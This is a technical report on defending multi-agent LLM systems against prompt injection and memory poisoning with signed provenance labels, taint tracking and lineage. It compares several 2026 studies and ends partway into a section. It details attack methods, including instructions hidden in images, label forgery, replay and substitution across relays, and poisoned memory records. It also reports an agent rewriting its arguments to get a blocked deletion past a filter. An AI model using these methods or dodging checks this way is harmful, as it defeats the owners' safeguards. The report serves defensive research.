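Suppose the finance department creates an integrity category called "finance" and gives it to the payment service. The service can then receive only messages that carry "finance". The program that looks up accounts in the company's records also has the category, so its messages get through. The reader agent doesn't have it and can't add it. A process that owns the category can accept a message that lacks it, which is much like a promotion.

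Each host runs one program, the exporter, that sends and receives all DStar messages. The account would travel as follows:

1. The owner of "finance" has its local exporter sign a certificate stating that host A's exporter may handle the category.
2. On host A, the operating system checks that the sending program may use the label. The exporter then replaces the local name of each category with a global one, which contains the public key of the exporter that created it.
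3. Host B's exporter checks the certificates back to the category's creator. It rejects the message if host A has no authority over "finance".
4. Host B's operating system delivers the message only to a program whose label permits it.

DStar encrypts the traffic between exporters and protects it with message authentication codes. A compromised host can therefore misuse only the categories whose owners trusted it. This relies on an operating system that enforces labels. On ordinary Linux, DStar's security depends on all the software on the machine.

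DStar's integrity categories mark trusted data, whereas most taint trackers mark untrusted data. Deleting a taint mark makes data look safer, but deleting an integrity category can only make it less trusted. In the invoice example, a relay that strips every label would stop the payment instead of approving it. Secrecy categories don't have this advantage, since deleting one would make a private file look public.

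*Fabric* (Liu, George and colleagues, 2009) describes a programming language and a network of machines that share labelled objects. A label names the people or organisations whose rules apply. For example, the policy "finance ← reader" means that the finance department allows the reader to influence the object. Before a machine accepts a remote call, it checks that the calling machine has enough authority for the labels involved.

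Fabric also lets untrusted machines carry copies of objects. All connections use SSL, the predecessor of TLS, but SSL alone can't protect an object from a machine that stores and forwards it. The original store therefore encrypts and signs each group of objects. The recipient fetches the decryption key directly from the store and can detect any change made by a carrier. A carrier could still supply an old signed copy. Fabric detects the outdated version number when the program tries to save its work, then reruns the operation.

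### Where connection security ends

TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https", encrypts a connection and detects changes to data in transit. Usually only the server proves its identity, so host A would need a certificate or another credential to prove its own to host B.

The table compares three routes. In each case, the trackers on both hosts are honest and host A sends the labels as ordinary fields.

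| Route | With TLS alone | With a tag over the text and label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The label arrives intact. | The tag adds little until someone stores or forwards the data. |
| Honest relay | The label arrives if the relay copies it. | Host B detects a lost or altered label. |
| Compromised relay | The relay can change the label without detection. | Host B rejects the changed label. |

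On a direct connection, only the two trackers can read or change the label, and host B has to rely on both anyway. A network router between them doesn't change this, since it forwards encrypted data it can't open.

When a relay reads a request between host A and host B, the request travels over two TLS connections, one from host A to the relay and one from the relay to host B. The relay decrypts the request and encrypts it again. If it changes the account's label from U to T before encrypting, both connections still pass every check, because TLS proves to host B only that the bytes came from the relay.

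A queue is a relay in this sense, even if every connection to it uses TLS. So is a load balancer that decrypts traffic before forwarding it. A relay can also drop labels by accident, for example if a programmer wrote it to copy only the supplier, amount and account, and someone later added labels to the request.

Host A computes a tag over the segment itself, so the tag stays valid however many connections the request crosses and however long it waits in a queue. Host B needs the right key but doesn't need to trust the machines in between to preserve the label. Yocam and colleagues tested a forged label on such a route, and only the version with an HMAC tag blocked it. The tag doesn't encrypt the request, so TLS is still useful for keeping the account number private.

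Neither TLS nor a tag can correct a label that host A's tracker got wrong.

### Sending a reference instead

Host A can also keep the text, label and lineage in a store that both hosts trust and give the relay only an opaque reference, such as `seg_4182`. The reference contains no label for the relay to change. FIDES does something similar within one process when it shows the model the name `invoice_0` in place of the invoice.

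Yocam and colleagues build their mediation layer around such references, which they call handles. The layer's ledger has a record for each segment and a list of the untrusted sources that have entered each agent's context. The invoice would pass through it like this:

1. When the extraction tool returns the invoice text, the layer records the text, the tool, the label and the references of all the inputs. It works out the inputs from references that it issued earlier, so the agent can't claim different ones.
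2. The layer adds the untrusted text to the list for the reader agent's context.
3. If the reader agent sends a message to another agent, the layer delivers it and updates the second agent's list.
4. When an agent requests a payment, the layer looks up every reference in the request and everything that those records depend on. It refuses if it finds an untrusted, altered or missing record.
5. The layer also refuses if untrusted text has entered the agent's context and nobody has promoted it.

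With this arrangement, the relay can choose only which reference to present. It could still present a genuine reference from a different request, such as one for last month's invoice, so host B must also check that the record belongs to the current task and that nobody has already used it.

Knowing a reference shouldn't be enough to read the data behind it. In Fabric, the store checks whether the requesting machine may read the object, and object identifiers contain random-looking numbers so that an attacker can't search for objects by guessing.

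The guarantee holds only if the store handles every tool result, every message between agents and every sensitive call. If the reader agent pastes the account number into a chat channel and another agent reads it there, the ledger has no record of where the number came from. Yocam and colleagues limit their guarantee to agents that have no such side channel. An outside model service or a partner's agent can easily introduce one.

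A shared store also creates new ways for the whole system to fail. If it goes offline, host B can either stop paying invoices or pay them without checking. If an operator restores it from yesterday's backup, references created since then won't resolve, and a layer like the one above will refuse every call that uses them. The worst case is that an attacker controls the store and can mark any stranger's text as trusted for every service that relies on it. HMAC tags on the records don't prevent this if the store also holds the key.

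Even a working store can reveal information, since each lookup shows who is about to use which data. Zeldovich and colleagues avoided this problem by putting certificates in the message, so the recipient can check them without contacting another machine. Self-contained messages also suit companies that can't agree on who should run the store.

### Labels in agent protocols

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard label for trust, though content such as images and links has an open-ended `_meta` field. A company could put its own label and an HMAC tag there, but only software written for the company's format would check them.

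The most relevant proposal is SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", which was still a draft in March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol post on tool annotations. A November 2025 summary in the discussion of the protocol's *SEP-1862* lists the proposed marks for results, which cover sensitive data, private data, data from outside systems, suspected malicious activity and the data's origin. Each item in a search result could have its own marks, and requests could carry marks too.

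The proposal's rules for combining marks work like the join in a taint tracker. Sensitivity can only rise during a session, a yes-or-no mark becomes "yes" for the combined data if any input is marked "yes", and the lists of origins grow as data mixes.

The proposed marks are not authenticated. The server that returns the data also declares the marks, and the summary mentions no tag or signature. An experimental Python toolkit by kapil8811 takes the same approach: servers declare the marks, and agents decide what to do with them. A relay could delete a mark, and a dishonest server could mark an attacker's invoice as harmless. Adding a tag would solve only the first problem.

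Signing tools doesn't label their output. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested a setup with signed and pinned MCP tools but no output labels. The agent passed on protected replies in 3 of 15 ordinary runs and in all 6 runs of two attacks in which the tool itself leaked nothing. The signatures helped establish which tool was running, but the replies had no label to show that the agent shouldn't share them.

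The missing labels matter more since Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions in July 2026, because a server can no longer use a session to record that a conversation has already taken in untrusted text. The client has to send that information with each request or include a reference to stored state. The identifiers that MCP servers issue for their own state, such as a shopping basket or an open file, don't show where the data came from.

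Developers who connect agents through Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025, should check whether their version defines a trust label for each message and whether an authentication tag or signature covers that label. Verifying the sending agent's identity is not enough, because a legitimate agent may pass on text from an outsider.

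## A direct test of signed labels against in-process taint tracking

In an October 2026 preprint, Yocam and colleagues tested two systems against the same attacks: a design with HMAC tags and an in-process taint tracker. Their design, decode-time provenance binding, uses the ledger and handles described in the previous section. It also puts a tag on every record so that a program outside the mediation layer can check a label.

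The attack starts with an email whose signature contains an ordinary-looking logo with an instruction hidden in the image file. Neither the recipient nor a filter that reads the email's text will see the instruction. If an agent runs a tool that extracts hidden or embedded text from the image, the tool returns the instruction as plain text, and other agents may take it for normal output. The design treats everything that such a tool returns as untrusted and prevents it from causing a sensitive action, without trying to work out which images contain instructions.

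### Creating a record

The operator writes two lists. The first contains the decode tools, such as image text recognition, which turn hidden or encoded content into readable text. The second contains the critical tools, which have effects outside the system, such as sending an email or making a payment.

Whenever a tool returns a result, the mediation layer records it in the ledger and gives the agent a handle, as described earlier. It labels the result untrusted if the tool is on the decode list or if any input is untrusted, and trusted otherwise. Untrusted results also go into the context's taint set, which is the list of untrusted sources mentioned in the previous section. The tag on each record is

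σ = HMAC(k, canonical(p, t, τ, π, δ))

Here k is the layer's key, p is the result, t is the tool, τ is the label, π is a note of how the result arose, and δ is the list of input identifiers. The function "canonical" turns the five fields into one string. The preprint doesn't define this function, and one of its earlier formulas joins the fields end to end. An implementation should use an encoding that preserves the boundaries between fields, for the reasons given earlier.

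For the invoice, δ would contain the email's identifier, and τ would be "untrusted" because the extraction tool is on the decode list.

### Checking a critical call

The layer allows any call to a tool that isn't on the critical list. For a critical call, it makes the two checks described in the previous section, first on every record that the call's arguments depend on and then on the context's taint set. It detects an altered record by recomputing the tag.

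The taint set makes this stricter than the policy for the short invoice program. Under that policy, the runtime could allow a payment to the account in the company's own records because that account had a trusted label. Under decode-time provenance binding, the layer would refuse the same payment because the untrusted invoice has entered the agent's context. Someone would have to promote the invoice data first. In one of the tests, a promotion let a legitimate payment through.

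The published procedure uses promotions only when it checks the taint set. If a call's arguments depend on an untrusted record, the layer blocks the call even after a promotion. A promoted account number therefore needs a new trusted record that doesn't list the original among its inputs, and the link between the two records must be kept in a separate log.

Yocam and colleagues give a short argument that the design is secure. To alter an untrusted record, an attacker would have to forge an HMAC tag. If the attacker leaves the record out of the call, it is still in the taint set. If the text came from a tool missing from the decode list, the operator has broken one of the stated assumptions. The argument is correct if its assumptions hold, but one of them is that the layer records everything each call depends on, and most of the practical difficulty is in meeting that assumption.

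### Results on the 24 payloads

The test system ran a real MCP server and passed each decoded instruction between several agents before the check. The 24 payloads combined eight ways of writing the instruction with three ways of hiding it in an image. Yocam and colleagues compared five configurations.

| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 24 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24 | 100% |
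| Keyword scanner | 15 | 62.5% |
| Pattern-matching parser | 15 | 62.5% |
| In-process taint tracker | 0 | 0% |
| Decode-time provenance binding | 0 | 0% |

Both text scanners caught three of the eight ways of writing the instruction and missed the other five, including one in harmless-sounding language. The scanners read the text after a tool had extracted it, so the hiding method made no difference to them, and the test gave them eight distinct cases, each repeated three times. Two of the hiding methods need a specialised extraction tool that an ordinary email assistant is unlikely to run.

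The taint tracker and the signed design both label the extracted text as untrusted and block the critical call, regardless of wording. They therefore produce the same result as long as the labels stay within one system.

The agents used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, but the model doesn't affect whether the layer allows a call. The preprint leaves measuring how often hidden text distorts the agent's summaries to future work, because this would require running the model. That suggests the test system made the critical call whenever no check stopped it, so the 100% figure for the undefended system probably doesn't measure how often the model follows planted instructions. Real agents often ignore such instructions, as they did in Leong's file-deletion trials.

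### A genuine label for the wrong data

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice for the reader agent to pay last month's bill again. The agent requests a payment and takes the supplier's name, account number and amount from the company's own records. Each of these values has a trusted label with a valid tag. The decision to pay came from the invoice, but the agent leaves the invoice out of its request.

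In valid-label substitution, an agent presents a genuine trusted label from unrelated data in place of the untrusted label on the data that drove its action. HMAC can't detect this because the agent hasn't forged anything.

In the test, an agent under the attacker's control had received a hidden instruction to export secrets. When it made the export call, the agent attached a trusted record from a harmless configuration lookup and omitted the record of the instruction.

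| What the check relies on | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The record that the agent presents | The agent omits the untrusted record | Allows the call, and the secrets leak |
| The layer's ledger and taint set | The agent omits the untrusted record | Refuses |
| The layer's ledger and taint set | The agent includes the untrusted record | Refuses |
| The layer's ledger and taint set | No untrusted text has entered the context | Allows the call |

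The taint set stops the attack because the layer added the hidden instruction to the set as soon as the extraction tool returned. The agent can choose which handles to present, but it can't remove anything from the set. The last row is a control, since a layer that refused every call would also have stopped the attack.

FIDES handles the same problem with its label for the whole conversation. Both designs have to keep a label for the decision to act as well as for the values in the call.

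In a cruder form of substitution, the agent attaches the label of the account on file to the attacker's account number. The payment service can prevent this by taking the account number from the tagged record, because the tag covers the record's content. If it verifies one record and then pays an account number from a separate field, the check doesn't prevent the substitution. Leong reports a similar gap in the sandbox harness, which gave the model the string submitted for checking instead of the content stored in the verified record. The sandbox results therefore show that the checker rejected bad records, but not that the model saw only verified text.

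### Removing one component at a time

Yocam and colleagues also turned off the design's four components one at a time and repeated three attacks. In the basic attack, the hidden instruction leads to a critical call and nobody tampers with a label. Valid-label substitution takes place within one system. In the forged-label attack, a relay changes a label to "trusted" and sends it to a remote verifier that has no access to the ledger.

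| Version | Basic attack | Valid-label substitution | Forged label across a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without marking decode tools' output | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Without HMAC | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Without lineage held by the layer | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Without a check before critical calls | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

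The system needs marking to produce untrusted labels and a check to act on them. Each of the other two components stops one attack that the other can't.

Within one system, HMAC made no difference to the outcome. The layer looks up records in its own ledger, which agents can't edit, so tagging those records adds very little protection. The remote verifier has no ledger, so it needs the tag to tell a genuine label from a false one. But the tag can't show that an agent left a record out, because only the ledger and taint set contain that information.

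In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) ran a similar ablation on a defence for agent memory. Their system signs each memory record with the writer's private key and tracks which earlier memories influenced it. They tested it against three attacks.

| Defence | An unregistered writer plants a record | The attacker plants a record that the agent signs | The agent summarises hostile text and signs the summary |
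|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and lineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

MemLineage uses digital signatures, but an HMAC tag would have the same limit. In both attacks that got past signatures, a legitimate writer had signed the harmful record. This supports the result in the ablation row without layer-held lineage. Ouyang and Hou didn't test lineage without signatures, so we can't tell from the ablation what signatures add once lineage is in place.

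### The taint tracker in the comparison

Yocam and colleagues built the taint tracker themselves rather than using an existing product or published system. They say the comparison isn't meant to show that their design beats a particular published defence.

The paper describes the tracker inconsistently. In the description of the five configurations, the tracker trusts the labels that agents present, but in the discussion of the ablation, the paper equates it with the version without HMAC, which keeps the ledger and ignores what agents report about their data.

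These would behave differently under valid-label substitution. A tracker that trusts presented labels should allow the attack, as the simple check did in the substitution test. The version without HMAC blocked it. The tracker as first described therefore lacks both HMAC and layer-held lineage, and the ablation has no row for that combination.

The only result reported for the tracker itself is 0 out of 24 on the basic attack, in which no agent misrepresents a label. The claim that the tracker fails once a label crosses a compromised relay depends on treating it as equivalent to the version without HMAC.

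That version is a better model of taint trackers like CaMeL and FIDES, which keep labels in their runtime and don't ask the model to supply them. So the ablation gives a reasonable picture of what such a tracker can do, though the tracker in the comparison may not. A tracker that keeps its own lineage can stop valid-label substitution inside one process, but it can't protect a label that it sends through a relay without a tag.

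### What 0 out of 24 means

The layer never reads the instruction's wording, so 24,000 more versions of the text would give the same result. For this reason, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate, which would be about 12% for 24 independent random trials with no successes, doesn't apply here. The attack could still succeed because of a programming error, a missing list entry or a channel the layer doesn't record, and varying the wording doesn't test for any of these.

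The results, like Leong's 750 rejections, are therefore best read as a test of whether the software follows its rules. Ouyang and Hou give no confidence intervals for their ablation because its outcomes don't vary. They repeated the test 1,000 times and got identical output each time.

A large number of attacks can also make such a test look more thorough than it is. Leong's attack battery has 473 entries, but 440 never reached the check, and the study counts those as blocked by construction. The only flaw the battery found, the timestamp error mentioned earlier, came from the other 33.

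Ouyang and Hou built a workflow in which an agent summarises an outside document in one session and acts on the summary in another. In the deterministic version, the undefended agent always takes the harmful action. When a live model, gpt-5.3-codex, made the decisions, the agent took that action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. The 95% confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%, so the live trials alone couldn't establish that the defence always works. Establishing that requires examining the rules and the code.

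### Messages outside the layer

In another test, an agent received the hidden instruction and passed it to a second agent, which then attempted a critical call. The layer refused the call when the message between the agents had gone through the layer. Yocam and colleagues list messages sent through a side channel as "not covered", which is consistent with the limit they place on their guarantee.

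An agent could also paraphrase the instruction and send its own version through the side channel. The paper suggests labelling everything an agent writes as untrusted once untrusted text has entered its context, but leaves this for future work. This would help only if the label travelled with the message.

If no single layer covers both host A and host B, the relay between them is a side channel. The lineage that protects against substitution on host A does not extend beyond that host, and host B has only the contents of the message.

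### What a remote verifier can check

Host B also needs the HMAC key to verify the tag, but the preprint assumes that the key never leaves the layer. For systems that span several hosts, Yocam and colleagues propose either sharing the key over a secure channel, which would let host B forge host A's records, or replacing HMAC with a digital signature.

In the relay tests, a genuine untrusted record still verified after 1, 3, 5 and 10 honest relays, and the verifier blocked the critical call each time. It also blocked the call when a compromised agent rewrote the text, changed the label or removed the tag. The tests don't include replay, and they include substitution only within one system. The published algorithm suggests that replay and substitution would both succeed against a remote verifier that checks only the tag.

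| Action by the relay | Verifier that checks only the tag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an untrusted label to trusted | Refuses | Test result |
| Rewrites the text | Refuses | Test result |
| Removes the tag | Refuses | Test result |
| Resends an old trusted record | Accepts | Inference from the algorithm |
| Sends a trusted record from unrelated data | Accepts | Inference from the algorithm |

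The five tagged fields don't include a session, a recipient or a time, so a trusted record replayed from last month's payment would still have a valid tag today, and host B couldn't tell from the record that it was old. Leong's sandbox did test replay. Its checker rejected all 150 records that were 400 seconds old, against a limit of 300, and all 150 whose single-use identifier it had already seen. It could do this because its records carried a time and an identifier.

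In a substitution attack, a compromised relay could drop host A's untrusted payment request and attach a trusted record from another task to the call. Host B would accept the record because its tag is genuine. On host A, the taint set would have revealed the substitution, but host B doesn't have that set. The ablation's "Blocked" entry for substitution under the full design therefore applies only where the check can read the ledger.

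The invoice system is in this situation if the relay is compromised and host B has only the key. One solution is for host A to complete its lineage check before it sends anything, then compute one tag over the whole payment request, including the label from the check, the session, the recipient and the time. The relay would then have no separate trusted pieces to rearrange.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses a similar idea for user approvals. Each approval covers the tool, the security-relevant value (such as the account to pay), the amount, a random identifier and a time. The system compares these with the exact action it is about to perform, then marks the approval as used. It therefore rejects an approval if the account has changed since the user approved the payment, or if the approval has already been used.

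### Listing every untrusted source

Yocam and colleagues also tested what happens when the decode list is wrong.

| Decode list | Hidden instruction | Legitimate critical call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Blocked | Allowed |
| Missing the tool that extracts the instruction | Succeeds | Allowed |
| Includes a harmless tool by mistake | Blocked | Refused |

The second row is the case of the forgotten extraction tool from the start of the report, where a false label gets a valid tag. The attacker's text also never entered the taint set, so both of the design's protections failed.

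The risk extends beyond tools that decode hidden content. The published algorithm marks a tool's output as trusted if the tool is not on the list of decode tools and none of its inputs is untrusted. A tool that reads a mailbox or fetches a web page doesn't decode hidden content, so the preprint's description gives no reason to list it. Its output would then be trusted, even if it included a visible instruction written by a stranger. This too is an inference from the algorithm, since all the attacks in the test were hidden in images. An operator using this design should list every tool that can return outside text.

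Distrusting tool outputs by default is safer. Louck's system trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted. If an engineer forgets to list a new tool, the system may refuse a legitimate payment, but it won't pay a stranger because of that tool's output. People also tend to notice a refused payment, but they may not notice a missing entry on a list of untrusted tools until someone exploits it.

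The same choice arises in MemLineage when the system can't determine which earlier memories influenced a new one. By default, it labels the new memory as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this default by manipulating the model that scores influence. They say operators who accept more false alarms can reverse it.

Louck tested both defaults on a simplified lineage defence with three language models. When the defence trusted memories of uncertain origin, 78% of attacks that relied on the agent's own summaries succeeded. When it distrusted them, none did, but it also refused every legitimate action whose origin was uncertain. Under both defaults, 74% of attacks succeeded when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text, because the defence could detect only that the text came from a trusted tool. Louck wrote this version of the defence for the comparison, so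 the percentages may not apply to MemLineage itself.

Labelling a tool's output by its inputs prevents this kind of repetition when the attacker's text is passed to the tool as an argument, but not when the tool retrieves the text itself. For example, a supplier database may contain account numbers that the finance department checked, next to a notes field that suppliers can edit. One label for the whole tool would mark either the notes as trusted or the account numbers as untrusted, so the code that reads the database has to label each field.

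The list must also cover every route by which text reaches the model. Leong found that signing only memory records left tool results unprotected, so an attacker could bypass the memory check by delivering the same false authority claim as fake tool output.

The list of critical tools has the same weakness, because the layer allows any call to a tool that isn't on the list. In Leong's sandbox, Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-execution tool that the check didn't cover. The sandbox ran nothing and returned a dummy result. In a live system, such a tool could give an agent another way to send the payment, so a new tool should count as critical until someone has reviewed it.

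## What a valid tag does not establish

Host B may be wrong to pay even when a payment request arrives with a valid tag. The request's content may derive from a stranger's email, or perhaps nobody with the authority to approve the payment wanted it. Attackers can exploit either gap without forging a tag, and several experiments from 2026 measure how often they succeed.

### False records from authorised writers

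In Sharma's tests of signed agent memory, rejecting untagged records stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database, but not attacks that used the normal path. For example, a legitimate user might give the simulated company's assistant a false figure for the largest expense allowed without the finance chief's approval. The signing service tags this statement like any other memory, and the assistant later repeats it to colleagues. Such attacks succeeded in 93–100% of cases both without a defence and when the system required tags.

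The tag still has some use once someone notices the false record. Because it covers the session, the company can find the session that wrote the record and remove anything else from the same source.

Sharma's second defence limits how much influence any one record can have, without trying to identify the false ones:

1. The system retrieves the 20 tagged records most relevant to the question.
2. It picks 5 of them at random and asks the model to answer from those alone.
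3. It repeats this with fresh random picks until it has five answers.
4. A second model, the judge, marks each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
5. The system returns an answer that has the most common mark.

Suppose 1 of the 20 records is false. A random pick of 5 misses it with probability 15/20, or 0.75, so each answer has a 0.25 chance of drawing on it. If the attacker needs at least three of the five answers, the chance of success is at most

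10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The 10.4% bound assumes that the model treats the false record as true every time it reads it. In 450 trials, the measured attack success rate was 8.0% (95% confidence interval: 5.8% to 10.9%).

Protection falls quickly as the attacker adds false records. Sharma tested two and three false records only in a small store of ten genuine records plus the false ones. The measured ranges below cover both identical copies and paraphrases of the false claim.

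| False records | Bound with 20 records in total | Bound in the small store | Measured in the small store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 41.5% | 37.8–43.1% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 81.2% | 80.0–83.1% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 94.5% | 92.7–96.2% |

The paraphrases slightly exceeded the bound each time, though by less than the margin of error. To bring the bound for three false records below 10%, the system would have to sample from 57 records. A company may not have 57 memories that bear on one question, and most picks would then contain little relevant text. Someone who can write one false record can usually write three, so the defence also needs limits on how much each user can add.

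The judge is necessary because comparing the answers' wording doesn't work. Answers based on the false record tend to repeat the same claim, while honest answers vary, so the false answer can win with only two of the five. In one run of 15 scenarios, the attacker won 14 when the system counted identical strings and 2 when it counted the judge's marks. (The second figure was lucky: over 30 repetitions, the rate was 37.8%.)

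A judge that can mark an answer as malicious has to know the true policy or work it out. A system with such a judge could discard malicious answers without a vote. Grouping the answers by meaning would not require knowing the true policy.

The proof also fails to account for ties. It assumes that a malicious answer needs three votes to win, but the procedure returns whichever of the three marks is most common. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one "neither" would tie, and the procedure has no rule for that. Requiring an outright majority would fix this.

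A simpler method, modelled on a system called A-MemGuard, did about as well against one false record, with an attack success rate of 3.8%, though it offers no bound. It compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the answer without memory if they disagree. The model knows nothing about the fictional company's policies, so it often can't answer without memory, and the comparison of the two methods doesn't include how many useful answers were lost this way.

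In another of Sharma's tests, the attacker only talked to the assistant, which then wrote and signed its own record of the conversation, including the attacker's false claim. The tag on each record was accurate because the assistant had written it. The false claim was retrieved for a later question in all 150 trials, and it led to a malicious answer in 65.3% of them without a defence and in 5.3% with sampling and voting.

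### Hostile text in the agent's own words

Suppose the reader agent opens a stranger's document claiming that Northgate Paper has changed banks, and saves a short note about the change. Weeks later, another task retrieves the note. Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage for this situation. Their signatures-only baseline also keeps an append-only log, so a reader can check that the log contains the memory and records any deletion. The note passes both the signature and log checks, but neither shows that the claim came from a stranger's document.

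MemLineage adds two kinds of number. Each memory has a trust level:

- 0: trusted
- 1: derived from trusted text
- 2: derived from untrusted text
- 3: external

Each link from an earlier text to a new memory also has a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the earlier text influenced the new one. The level of a new memory c is

trust(c) = max over its parents p of [w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

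The parents are the texts in the model's context when it wrote c. The bracket equals 1 if the weight w is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. For example, if τ is 0.3 and the note's parents are the stranger's document (level 3, weight 0.9) and the company's address book (level 0, weight 0.5), the note's level is 3. A sensitive call that relies on the note therefore fails the check.

This is the join rule from taint tracking with a filter that ignores weak influences. An operator can remove the filter by giving every parent a weight of 1. The alternatives are to have a second language model estimate the weights, or to calculate them from attention inside the agent's own model.

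Ouyang and Hou prove that if a text is untrusted (level 2 or 3), every later memory connected to it by a chain of strong links is also untrusted, however many sessions pass. A link is strong if its weight is above τ. The proof goes one link at a time. Each new memory takes the highest level among its strong parents, so its level can't be lower than that of the previous memory on the chain.

The label is lost at the first rewriting whose weight falls below the threshold τ. Ouyang and Hou tested this with weights that shrink by 30% with each rewriting: 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth, so the fifth memory becomes fully trusted under the default described earlier. They conclude that a system that allows five rewritings needs a threshold of 0.10 or lower, which also marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

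Besides the ablation described earlier, the MemLineage paper reports tests of six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. When the agent was set up to be easily misled by tool output, all six attacks succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage. With AgentDojo's ordinary attack, the undefended agent failed in only one of the six cases. The first result therefore shows what the defence does after a model has been fooled, and the second suggests that models may not be fooled often.

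The software appears to record less than the theorem assumes. By default, it treats only the results of the latest memory search as possible parents. If the agent retrieved the hostile document, searched for something harmless, and then wrote its note, the software wouldn't list the document as a possible parent, even though the model had read it.

The check before a sensitive call also covers the memories referenced in the call's arguments. An invoice can lead the agent to pay last month's bill again without supplying any of those arguments, so this check could miss it, much as a simple label check misses valid-label substitution.

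### A valid permission for an unwanted action

Knowing where a request came from doesn't settle whether to carry it out. Leong's sandbox trials separate these two decisions. In the paper's 20 October 2026 version, Leong withdraws several claims from the first version, including one that models recognised forged claims of authority and obeyed them anyway. The keyword test behind that claim had mostly matched phrases with the opposite meaning. When two other models reviewed 150 GPT-4.1-mini answers, they found at most one that called the claim of authority fabricated. Leong also retracts statements about having notified vendors and released the code, so nobody outside can rerun the trials yet.

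The sandbox has two checks. The first examines a record's tag, age and identifier before the model sees the record. It rejected the 750 bad records mentioned earlier. The second examines every deletion call. The runtime holds a token naming the folder in which the agent may delete files, and the model never sees the token.

In the 42 trials that led to 31 permitted but unwanted deletions, a validly signed tool record contained a request for the agent to delete something inside that folder. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate permission on someone else's behalf.

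In another 150 trials, the owner had approved a deletion, and the agent carried it out in 120. Many of the failures happened because the sandbox cut off Claude's output after 500 tokens. With a higher limit, the agents made 144 of the 150 wanted deletions and 36 of the 42 unwanted ones. The check can't distinguish the two groups because every call names a permitted folder and has a valid token.

The token did limit the damage, as the check refused all 83 attempts by agents to delete something outside the folder. In 34 of these, the path went through a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted folder that points elsewhere. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Even a narrow permission therefore depends on the checker and the file system interpreting a path the same way.

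A narrower token would help with unwanted deletions too. If the token named one file chosen by the owner, a hostile record couldn't redirect the deletion to another file. But an agent that tidies a folder every night can't ask its owner about each file, so it needs a broader permission, and a hostile record can then get it to delete any file that permission covers.

### Inputs that nobody signs

Leong found that signing only memory records leaves tool results unprotected, and text can also reach the model in other ways. The table lists routes into the reader agent and what a tag could show about each.

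| Route | What a valid tag could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an invoice | The extraction tool on host A produced this text. | A stranger wrote the invoice. |
| The agent's memory | The agent stored this record. | The record may summarise a hostile document. |
| A message from another agent | That agent sent this message. | An outsider may have misled that agent. |
| A queue of tasks | A program with the key added this task. | Someone may have tricked the program into adding it. |
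| A file that a shell command wrote | Often nothing, because the write bypassed the signing service. | Anyone who influenced the command may have chosen the text. |

In a separate test, Leong simulated a filter against attacks delivered through a memory record, a tool result, a task queue and a mid-conversation memory update. Replacing the planted text with a notice that verification had failed reduced the average attack success rate across 37 models from 45.2% to 2.5%. For the memory record and the tool result, none of the 10,245 filtered responses contained the forbidden call. The filter didn't verify any tags, so the test shows the effect of removing hostile text, not how reliably a real system would find it.

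The remaining failures came from the other two routes. GPT-4o-mini made the forbidden call in every filtered trial with the task queue, even though the filter had removed the attacker's entry. The legitimate tasks and the rest of the conversation were enough to prompt the call. A check before the call is therefore still necessary, even when every input is filtered.

Blocking one route may also push attacks onto another. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks agents' tool calls, and reports on an agent system whose operators restricted its ability to run commands. After that, the number of attacks that reached their goal through a reading tool rose from three to eight. Without a count of attempts before and after, these numbers don't give a rate, but they support testing every route for the same harmful outcome.

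### Searching for copied text

A system that doesn't carry labels could try to recognise outside text in tool calls. AGATE does this by storing fingerprints of overlapping 12-character stretches from the files, web pages and tool results that the agent reads. Before a call that sends data across a protected boundary, it checks the call's arguments for the same stretches. A match can block the call, depending on the policy for that source and destination.

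AGATE checks permission separately. The tool must be on the operator's list of allowed tools, or the host system must have approved the call. An approval covers the exact arguments and expires, and text in a document can't create one.

The agent got past the text search in a mailbox cleanup test. Its instructions allowed permanent deletion only with a standing authorisation, and an attacker had planted a false one in its memory. AGATE refused the first call because the arguments matched outside text. The agent then rewrote them, and the deletion call went through. The tool was a dummy, so it deleted no messages. A translation or close paraphrase could also defeat the search, because it may share no 12-character stretch with the original.

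The search also interferes with legitimate work. AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight refusals to legitimate reuse of content, two to matching file names, and one to a transfer that the policy did forbid. Users often want text moved from one file to another. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these tasks failed, and an agent can sometimes finish another way after a refusal.

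A taint label that covers the model's whole context would avoid the first problem, because the label stays in place when the model rewrites the text. It would not solve the second, because text copied from an outside file is still outside text even when the user wants it copied.

Permission to use a tool doesn't make the data in the call trustworthy either. In one scenario from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to merge a log of recent events into its own history, and an attacker has placed a forged user approval in the log. Agents without AGATE copied the approval into the tool call on both platforms they tested. If host A then tagged the merged history, the forged approval would have a valid tag.

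### One line before the signature

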